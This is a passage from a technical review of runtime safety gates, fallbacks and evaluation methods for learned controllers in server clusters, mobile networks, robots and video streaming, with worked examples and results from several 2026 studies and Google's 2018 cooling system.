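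The margin has to allow for constant checking. An ordinary 95% bound fails in 5% of cases, so with 20 independent checks the chance of at least one failure is 64%. Drift2Act uses a bound that has a 95% probability of holding at all steps of the run simultaneously.

A simple way for the operator to build such a bound is to divide the 5% chance of failure equally among all the checks, though this needs more labels than the best methods. The table gives the number of labels each check then needs if none of them shows an error.

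| Tolerated risk | One check only | Each of 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 45 |
| 1% | 299 | 986 |

Drift2Act can work with a few labels partly because the risk limit in its tests was 20%. For a network or cluster with a 1% limit, the same approach needs many times more labels.

The guarantee requires that each error is scored between 0 and 1 and that the labelled steps are a uniform random sample of the window. The steps don't have to be independent, because the randomness comes from the sampling. This is an advantage over counting clean uses of a stored action, where successive steps couldn't be counted separately. But the bound covers only the average risk over the window, not the risk at the next step. With a window of 1,000 steps, if risk suddenly rises from 0 to 50%, the true average takes 400 steps to rise above 20%. In the cluster, that is 67 minutes, although the margin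 would usually trigger the alarm sooner.

Lamaakal and colleagues tested the system on three image streams that changed over time. One came from a series of hospitals, one moved between sketches, paintings and photographs, and one contained artificial changes. Labels arrived 50 steps late. The table shows the number of safety violations.

| Method | Hospitals | Picture styles | Artificial changes |
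|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 63 | 52 |
| Continuous adaptation | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 7 | 11 | 8 |
| Drift2Act | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the hospital images, Drift2Act took 20 steps to detect a change, about the same as the method that only raised alarms (22) and the version without the bound (19). But it recovered in 62 steps, compared with 98 without the bound and 210 for the alarm-only method, so the improvement came from how it responded. Its total cost, in the units the researchers assigned to each action, was 24.6, compared with 18.7 without the bound and 58.0 for continuous adaptation.

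The system also matches its response to the probable type of change. It estimates the probability of each type from the distance between input windows and from changes in the model's confidence and calibration, then uses a table of expected benefits to choose which correction to try. A gate could similarly use the fallback and collect new data when inputs are unfamiliar, and set new validity ranges when servers slow down. Retraining after a sensor fault would not help, because the estimator would learn from wrong readings.

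These tests used image classifiers. The results may not carry over to a controller because its actions, unlike a classifier's answers, affect the next input. A cluster already measures whether each executed action led to a violation, so the operator can count violations without sampling actions to label. Random sampling is more useful for outcomes that take more work to determine, such as those of rejected proposals. The operator could sample some of these proposals from the last day, run them in an up-to-date simulator, and bound the share that the gate judged wrongly.

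### Stale, missing and false readings

All these methods assume that the telemetry is correct and recent. Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2026), in *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control*, give rules for cases where it may not be. In their simulated mobile network, an AI agent proposes changes such as putting a cell to sleep, and a separate program decides whether to carry them out. Each proposal includes the time the agent's telemetry was taken. The program rejects an energy-saving proposal if the telemetry is more than 30 seconds old, and a proposal to protect service agreements if it is more than 10 seconds old.

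Below the limit, age still counts against a proposal. The program calculates its own risk score with these default weights:

risk = 0.3 · action type + 0.3 · age/age limit + 0.2 · conflict + 0.2 · utilisation.

For example, a medium-risk energy-saving action has a type value of 0.5. If there are no conflicting proposals, utilisation is 40% and the telemetry is fresh, the score is 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23. This is below the 0.30 threshold, so the program executes the action. If the telemetry is 20 seconds old, the score is 0.43, and the program requests more evidence first. It rejects outright any proposal that scores 0.80 or above.

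The program also requests evidence if its score differs from the agent's by more than 0.15, or if another proposal affects the same resources. In both cases, it rejects the proposal if the evidence can't arrive in time. It makes an exception only for an action whose sole problem is a medium score, provided the action is reversible, its risk is at most 0.50 and no precondition is open.

The program rejected all 5,000 outdated inputs in a test of each of the two tasks. A version with a single fixed risk threshold and no age limit rejected about 30%. Liu and colleagues describe the program's result as a check that the rule works as written, because the program rejects any input older than the age limit by design. The test doesn't cover telemetry with a wrong time stamp.

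The results in normal operation are less clear. For energy saving, 2.98% of the executed actions were unsafe, only slightly less than the 3.18% when the program executed almost every proposal. Unsafe actions made up 1.4% of all decisions instead of 3.2%, but much of that reduction seems to come from executing only about 48% of the proposals. The two versions executed different sets of actions, and Liu and colleagues don't treat them as a fair safety comparison.

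Rejecting a proposal leaves the mobile network as it was, but a gate in a control loop has to execute something, so stale readings also affect its choice of fallback. Suppose the last load reading in the cluster was 1,000, and the load can rise by 40 in each ten-second step. This example leaves out the time servers take to start. If the reading is fresh, the load can reach 1,040 before the next decision, so thirteen servers are enough. If the reading is 30 seconds old, the load can reach 1,160, and the gate needs fifteen. All twenty servers together are safe up to 1,600, which the load could reach by the next decision if the reading is 140 seconds old. Beyond that age, no setting is verified, and the gate should alert an operator and start turning requests away. The age limit can therefore be based on how fast the system changes instead of a general rule.

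A missing value must stay marked as missing. If the software fills the gap with a zero, the cluster appears to have no load, and removing servers looks harmless. Repeating the last value is acceptable only if the gate keeps that value's original time stamp.

Checking the age of readings doesn't catch every fault. A stuck sensor can send the same latency every ten seconds with a new time stamp. Comparing that latency with a different measurement may reveal the fault. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average number of requests in the cluster equals the load multiplied by the average latency. At 1,200 requests per second and 40 milliseconds, that is 48 requests. If a separate counter shows 80 requests while the sensor still reports 40 milliseconds, one of the two is wrong. If the counter shows 80 and the sensor reports 67 milliseconds, the readings agree and the servers have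 probably slowed down.

This comparison works only if the counter doesn't get its data from the sensor. More generally, a monitor is unreliable if it depends on the same falsified measurements as the controller, as Al-Eryani (2026) argues in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*.

After a fault, the operator should remove the affected steps from the training log and from the records of stored actions. Otherwise, a sensor stuck at 40 milliseconds for an hour would leave 360 steps recorded as clean that may not have been.

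## Measuring responsiveness against constraint compliance

A gate that rejects every proposal can get a perfect safety score, as in the earlier example of the simulated hopping robot that never moved forward. A gate that reacts too late can also score well on average if dangerous moments are rare. A useful test therefore measures both how well the system stays within its limits and how often, how quickly and for how long the gate takes control.

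### Six measures

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Violations by executed actions | Steps at which a reading breaks the constraint, as a share of all steps, with the size and duration of each violation |
| Intervention rate | Steps at which the gate replaces the proposal, as a share of all steps |
| Violations during fallback | Steps with a violation while the fallback is in control, as a share of fallback steps |
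| Performance lost | Extra energy, lower throughput or lost reward, compared with the ungated controller in the same conditions |
| Time to intervene | From the start of the danger until the fallback's action takes effect |
| Time to return control | From the first step at which the controller's proposals are safe again until the gate executes them |

In the invented server cluster, a day has 8,640 ten-second steps. Suppose the fallback runs for 432 of them, an intervention rate of 5%, and the day has nine violations, six of them during fallback. The overall violation rate is 0.10%, but it is 1.4% while the fallback runs and 0.04% the rest of the time. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because the gate calls the fallback when a violation is already more likely. To judge the fallback fairly, an engineer can start both controllers from the same states in a simulator.

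A violation during fallback may also result from an earlier action. New servers take 20 seconds to start, so if the learned controller removes too many servers, the system can break the limit after the gate has taken over. The log should record when each violation occurred and which action made it unavoidable.

Performance loss needs to be measured separately because keeping violations low can reduce performance. SafeSlice, for example, used more bandwidth than its controller did alone.

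Time to intervene includes the detection delay from the previous section and the time the new action needs to take effect. Engineers can measure it exactly if they cause the danger themselves, for instance by doubling the load at a known moment. An average hides the slowest cases, so they should also report the 95th percentile. They should count events in which the gate never intervened as misses, because leaving them out makes an unreliable gate look fast.

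### Twelve steps with an unsuitable action

In an earlier example, the load jumped to 1,100 requests per second and the gate ran a stored setting of twelve servers, which gives a mean latency of 120 milliseconds. If a hold time keeps that setting in place for 12 steps (120 seconds), 132,000 requests arrive while mean latency is more than twice the limit of 50 milliseconds.

Only some of these requests take longer than 50 milliseconds. In the queue model behind the latency formula, if each server handles requests in order of arrival, that share is e^(−50/mean latency). With twelve servers this is 66%, or about 87,000 requests. With the fourteen servers that the controller proposed, mean latency would have been 47 milliseconds and the share 34%, or about 45,000. The intervention therefore caused roughly 42,000 more requests to take longer than 50 milliseconds.

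A daily summary could easily hide this. Twelve steps are 0.14% of a day, so the intervention rate and the violation rate would both be 0.14%. The violation rate during fallback, however, would be 100%, and the time to return control would be the full two minutes, because the controller's proposal met the limit from the start.

The hold time caused most of the damage. If the gate had ordered sixteen servers at the first bad reading, after 10 seconds, they would have been running after 30 seconds, and only 33,000 requests would have arrived above the limit. Each further step of holding adds 11,000 requests. A hold time should delay the return to the learned controller but never stop the gate from switching to a better fallback.

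### Drawing the trade-off curve

To draw a trade-off curve, an engineer runs the same test at several thresholds and plots violations against interventions or against performance lost. The calibration example from the section on thresholds can serve as data, with four groups of 2,000 proposals that had average scores of 0.002, 0.010, 0.020 and 0.060 and observed risks of 0.2%, 1%, 4% and 12%. The fallback violates in 0.5% of cases. To keep the calculation simple, every proposal in a group has the group's average score.

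The last column shows the same gate after a software update slowed the servers. The scores are unchanged, but the risks have risen to 1%, 3%, 8% and 20%, and the fallback's risk to 2%. All these numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Intervention rate | Violations, familiar conditions | Violations, slower servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0% | 4.30% | 8.00% |
| 0.040 | 25% | 1.43% | 3.50% |
| 0.015 | 50% | 0.55% | 2.00% |
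| 0.005 | 75% | 0.43% | 1.75% |
| 0 | 100% | 0.50% | 2.00% |

In familiar conditions, violations rise slightly at the end because the fallback is riskier than the safest proposals, in line with the break-even result. After the update, violations at a threshold of 0.015 almost quadruple, but the intervention rate is still 50%, so the operator cannot detect the increase from that rate. No threshold brings violations back to 0.55%, because the fallback has become worse too. The operator therefore needs a separate curve for each kind of condition the system might encounter.

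The table also leaves out how the threshold affects later states, so in a running system the engineer has to rerun the test for each point on the curve.

Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *TRACE*, using a simulated robot that follows a person past similar-looking people. When the risk score reaches the threshold, their gate cuts forward speed to a quarter and sideways speed to 60%, and leaves turning unchanged. The researchers could calculate how often other thresholds would have triggered the gate from the scores recorded in one run. To find the collision rates, however, they had to rerun 1,380 episodes for each threshold, with five separately trained controllers.

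| Threshold | Steps at or above the threshold | Episodes ending in collision | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 13.78% | 43.99% |
| 0.83 | 2.95% | 12.52% | 44.44% |
| 0.85 | 2.18% | 12.97% | 44.12% |
| 0.868 | 1.59% | 9.83% | 46.02% |
| 0.88 | 1.27% | 12.09% | 44.41% |
| 0.90 | 0.81% | 12.45% | 44.16% |

The gate reduced collisions at every threshold, but the reduction was large only at 0.868, the value Lyu and colleagues had chosen on tuning data. Raising the threshold to 0.88 barely changed the trigger rate but lost more than half of that reduction. This is hard to explain if the score ranks danger smoothly, and they report it as a limitation.

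The trigger rates in the table come from the earlier recording, so they may not match how often the gate acted in the new runs. A later change to the code for one input feature reduced the gate's activity to 0.18% of steps. Every point on a trade-off curve should therefore include the intervention rate measured in its own run.

### Four comparisons

A gate can be compared with four baselines. Running the system with no gate shows how many violations there were to prevent, and running the fallback permanently shows whether the learned controller is worth keeping. A simple rule, such as a limit on queue length, shows whether the risk estimator adds anything to an ordinary measurement. The fourth baseline intervenes as many times as the gate does, but at other moments. Without it, a gate may seem to predict danger even if slowing the system at any moment would have helped just as much.

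The robot tests include all four. The table gives changes from the ungated robot, in percentage points.

| Test | Steps slowed | Collisions | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gate | 1.6% | −4.0 | +2.0 |
| Permanent slowdown | 100% | −7.6 | −36.9 |
| Rule: slow down when close to the person | about 1.6% | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Slow down at random times | 1.6% | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Risk gate, score delayed by 37 steps | 0.8% | +0.2 | −0.3 |

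Slowing the robot permanently prevents the most collisions, but success falls to 6.5% because the robot loses the person. Slowing it at random times has no benefit, which is good evidence that the gate's timing matters. The delayed version is a weaker comparison because it acts only half as often as the gate.

Lyu and colleagues also measured how much their results vary by chance. Re-evaluating an unchanged controller could shift the collision rate by up to 1.4 points, so the effect of the simple rule is too small to interpret. They then ran the gated and ungated robots at the same time on the same machines. The gate reduced the collision rate by 3.77 points, compared with an average difference of 0.29 points between pairs of identical ungated robots.

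This check overturned another result. The original gate received people's positions and identities directly from the simulator. With a learned person detector instead, the gate first seemed to reduce collisions by 1.09 points (p = 0.004). But each gated run came after its ungated reference run. When both ran at the same time, the difference shrank to 0.22 points, no more than would be expected by chance. The gate therefore has no demonstrated benefit with the kind of vision a real robot would use. An operator who compares this month's gated system with last month's ungated one risks the same mistake.

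### A gate that replaced 22.6% of proposals

Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, tested a gate for network slicing. Three learned controllers each manage one group of mobile traffic. At every step, a controller proposes keeping the current settings, raising or lowering the group's radio resources by 10%, switching the method for scheduling users, or switching the method and changing resources together. The gate then works as follows:

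1. Keep the three actions to which the controller gives the highest probability.
2. Call the state risky if the forecast of service quality is low or a separate risk score is high. In a risky state, remove the actions that cut resources. Also remove "keep the current settings" if recent forecasts have been inaccurate.
3. Predict the effect of each remaining action one step ahead. Score it on this prediction, the controller's preference and the accuracy of recent forecasts.
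4. Execute the controller's proposal unless step 2 removed it or another action scores at least 0.015 higher. If no action remains, switch the scheduling method in a risky state and keep the settings otherwise.

The test covered 150,000 decisions by controllers from ten training runs. In risky states, the controllers proposed a prohibited cut 16.79% of the time, and the gate executed none of these cuts. This confirms that the program applies step 2 correctly, but as Eftekhari and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the network was safe.

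The gate replaced 33,911 proposals, an intervention rate of 22.6%. About 30,000 decisions fell in risky states, and the gate replaced roughly 31% of those. So about 70% of all replacements happened in states where the ban didn't apply, because the gate's model ranked another action higher. An operator would want to count these separately from interventions that enforce a constraint.

The table compares four setups: the controllers with the full gate, the controllers with only the ban on cuts, the controllers alone, and a fixed rule. "Recovered" means a risky state ended within ten steps.

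| System | Mean reward | Recovered | Average steps, recovered cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers alone | 0.189 | 65.5% | 2.85 |
| Controllers with the ban | 0.246 | 80.9% | 3.21 |
| Full gate | 0.278 | 90.6% | 3.20 |
| Fixed rule | 0.302 | 97.6% | 3.30 |

The ban alone replaced 22.2% of proposals, almost as many as the full gate, but the full gate's recovery was 9.7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 15.1). This advantage therefore comes from choosing better when to intervene and what to execute, rather than from intervening more often.

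The last column is misleading on its own. The controllers alone seem to recover fastest only because their average leaves out the third of cases in which they didn't recover.

The fixed rule did best, although it involves no learning. It adds resources whenever the forecast or the risk score looks bad, and it never cuts them. The test favored this strategy because the simulated groups didn't share a limited supply of radio resources and the reward included no penalty for using more. In a real cell, giving one group more resources can leave less for another. Eftekhari and colleagues don't claim that the learned system is better than the rule, and an operator would have little reason to prefer it until it does better in a test with shared resources.

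Two features of the test also favour the full gate. The gate predicts the effects of actions with the same equations that the simulator uses, so its predictions of them are never wrong. The reward also includes the forecast itself, so it can rise even when recovery gets worse. When the researchers deliberately shuffled the forecasts, the mean reward rose from 0.281 to 0.320 while recovery fell from 95.3% to 92.5%.

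The ban also applies only when a warning activates it, so a gate can have a perfect record in the states it flags as risky and still miss most drops below the quality limit. In a separate check, quality fell below the limit within three steps in 54% of cases. The forecast and the risk score together flagged only 32.5% of these drops, with false alarms in 1.9% of the other cases.

A more detailed simulation tested the six commands one at a time. Adding resources reduced mean delay from 86 to 59 milliseconds, and cutting them raised it to 119. This supports the direction of the ban, but the simulation didn't run the complete gate.

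### Replaying logs

The easiest test is to run recorded states and proposals through the gate. This shows how often the gate would have intervened, how long each decision takes, and how the software handles late or missing readings. As with rejected proposals, the log can't show the outcome of an action the system never executed. Once the gate selects such an action, the later recorded states also differ from those that would have followed it.

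A more informative replay takes only the outside conditions from the log and runs the controller again in a simulator. *SafeLink-Agent* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for video streaming over Starlink satellites. It replays measured connection speeds and simulates the player's choices, which is reasonable if those choices barely affect the speed. A cluster simulator could replay recorded request arrivals in the same way, but slow responses may cause users to retry, adding load that the recording doesn't contain.

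Xie and colleagues use these replays to test changes to a controller that is already in service. When new conditions cause long interruptions, a large language model proposes a change, such as a different setting for those conditions or an extra check while the controller runs. Before accepting it, the system requires all of the following:

- On the new conditions, the share of sessions with severe interruptions falls by a set margin.
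- The average interruption in the worst sessions also falls by a set margin.
- Viewing quality doesn't drop by more than a set tolerance.
- On a stored collection of earlier conditions, the controller's behaviour stays within tolerance.

The last requirement prevents a change that reduces violations in one condition from increasing them overall. In an invented example, a new threshold for the cluster's gate reduces violations during surges from 5% to 1% but raises them on ordinary days from 0.1% to 0.4%. The change would pass a test on surges alone, but if surges take up 2% of the time, it doubles the overall rate from 0.2% to 0.4%.

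With this procedure, the share of sessions with severe interruptions fell from 2.60% to 0.40% under RobustMPC, a conventional streaming controller, and from an average of 39.01% to 9.79% under learned controllers. Almost one session in ten under the learned controllers still had a severe interruption, so a change that passes the checks is better than what came before but may still not be good enough. The same test would suit changes to a gate's threshold, estimator or stored actions.

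### Simulating shifted conditions

Recordings contain only what has already happened, so simulation has to add surges, slower servers, failed sensors and combinations of these. Engineers can choose some conditions by hand, and an automatic search can find others that nobody thought of. Hè and colleagues used such a search to expose weaknesses in three network controllers.

They also turned their findings into a gate. At each step of a bad scenario, they compared the learned controller's action with that of the conventional algorithm that did best in that scenario. From these comparisons they learned rules with three possible results: leave the action alone, back off or push harder. A rule that fires corrects the proposed action by a limited amount or restricts which actions the controller may choose.

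Most gates only make a controller more cautious, so the instruction to push harder is unusual. Sage needs it on a fast link with occasional packet loss, where it slows down far too much. Park, a learned controller that assigns jobs to servers, sent 76.3% of jobs to one slow server in the scenarios the search found, although at least one fast server was idle at 98% of steps. One of the rules for Park detects when a small job arrives while the slow server has a backlog, and others make fast servers available again.

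In the first round, the rules closed between 79% and 85% of the performance gap on separate test traces from these scenarios. They also slightly improved performance in normal conditions. Retraining the controllers on difficult scenarios often worsened performance in normal conditions, and in one case Sage's gap in those conditions grew to 15 times its original size.

Hè and colleagues reran the search on the protected controllers, which is a much harder test than repeating the known bad cases. After three rounds, the average gap in the scenarios the search found for Sage fell from 63.8% to 3.8%. Park ended at 2.4%, though the paper gives its starting gap as 43.5% in one place and 33.5% in another. For Sage, checking the rules increased the decision time from 41% of its 10-millisecond control interval to at most about 50%.

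These results concern lost performance, but pushing for higher performance could break a constraint. In a cluster, a rule that corrects excessive caution might remove one server too many, so the action it proposes should pass the same risk check as any other.

### Running the gate without authority

In the next stage, the gate receives live telemetry and proposals and logs its decisions, while the existing control system keeps running the cluster. This tests delays, missing data and the intervention rate under real conditions without any risk from the gate's choices. The trial should last long enough to include the weekly peak and at least one software update.

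The existing system still determines the outcomes at this stage, so they can't show whether the gate's replacements would have been better. Disagreement between the two is also weak evidence that the gate is better. When Eftekhari and colleagues compared their gate with the fixed rule in identical states, the two chose different actions 77.7% of the time. The gate therefore wasn't copying the rule, but the rule still had better results when each system ran on its own.

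An engineer can learn more by sorting the disagreements. If the gate would have rejected an action that the existing system executed safely, the rejection is probably a false alarm. If the gate would have accepted an action that was followed by a violation, the case is a missed danger. Replacement actions that the system never tried have to be tested in the simulator.

### A limited rollout

Only a live trial shows how the real system responds to the gate's actions. The trial can start on a small part of the system, with a narrow range of permitted actions and an operator who can restore the old control at any time. The comparison group should run at the same time. For example, an operator could randomly assign clusters to the gate or the old control, then swap them after a week.

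Rare violations make such trials long. Each group needs about 4,700 independent cases to distinguish a violation rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each hour counts as one independent case, that takes about 196 days with one cluster in each group, or 20 days with ten. Latency differences usually show up sooner, so they can serve as an early warning, but they can't replace the count of violations.

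### Google's cooling system

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned system that Google introduced in stages. From 2016 it recommended cooling settings, which operators reviewed and applied. The operators found this too much work and asked whether the system could apply the settings itself. By August 2018 it was doing so in several data centres, within a deliberately narrow operating range.

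Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discards low-confidence actions and checks the best remaining ones against safety limits set by the operators. The local control system then checks the instructions against its own limits. If the learned system violates a safety constraint, control passes smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can also switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

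Gamble and Gao report average energy savings of around 30%, up from 12% when direct control began nine months earlier. This is useful evidence that an operator can run a learned controller with a gate and a fallback in an important industrial system. But the savings are relative to historical performance, so changes in equipment or demand could account for part of them. Running similar sites under the conventional rules at the same time would have given a stronger comparison.

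The account describes the safety mechanisms but reports almost none of the measures listed at the start of this section. It states that the system operates safely and dependably, but not how many constraint violations occurred, how often the local check rejected an action, how often control passed to the neutral state or the rules, how long those transfers took, or how often operators chose to leave AI control. Nine months of five-minute steps amount to about 79,000 decisions per site, enough to estimate several of these rates.
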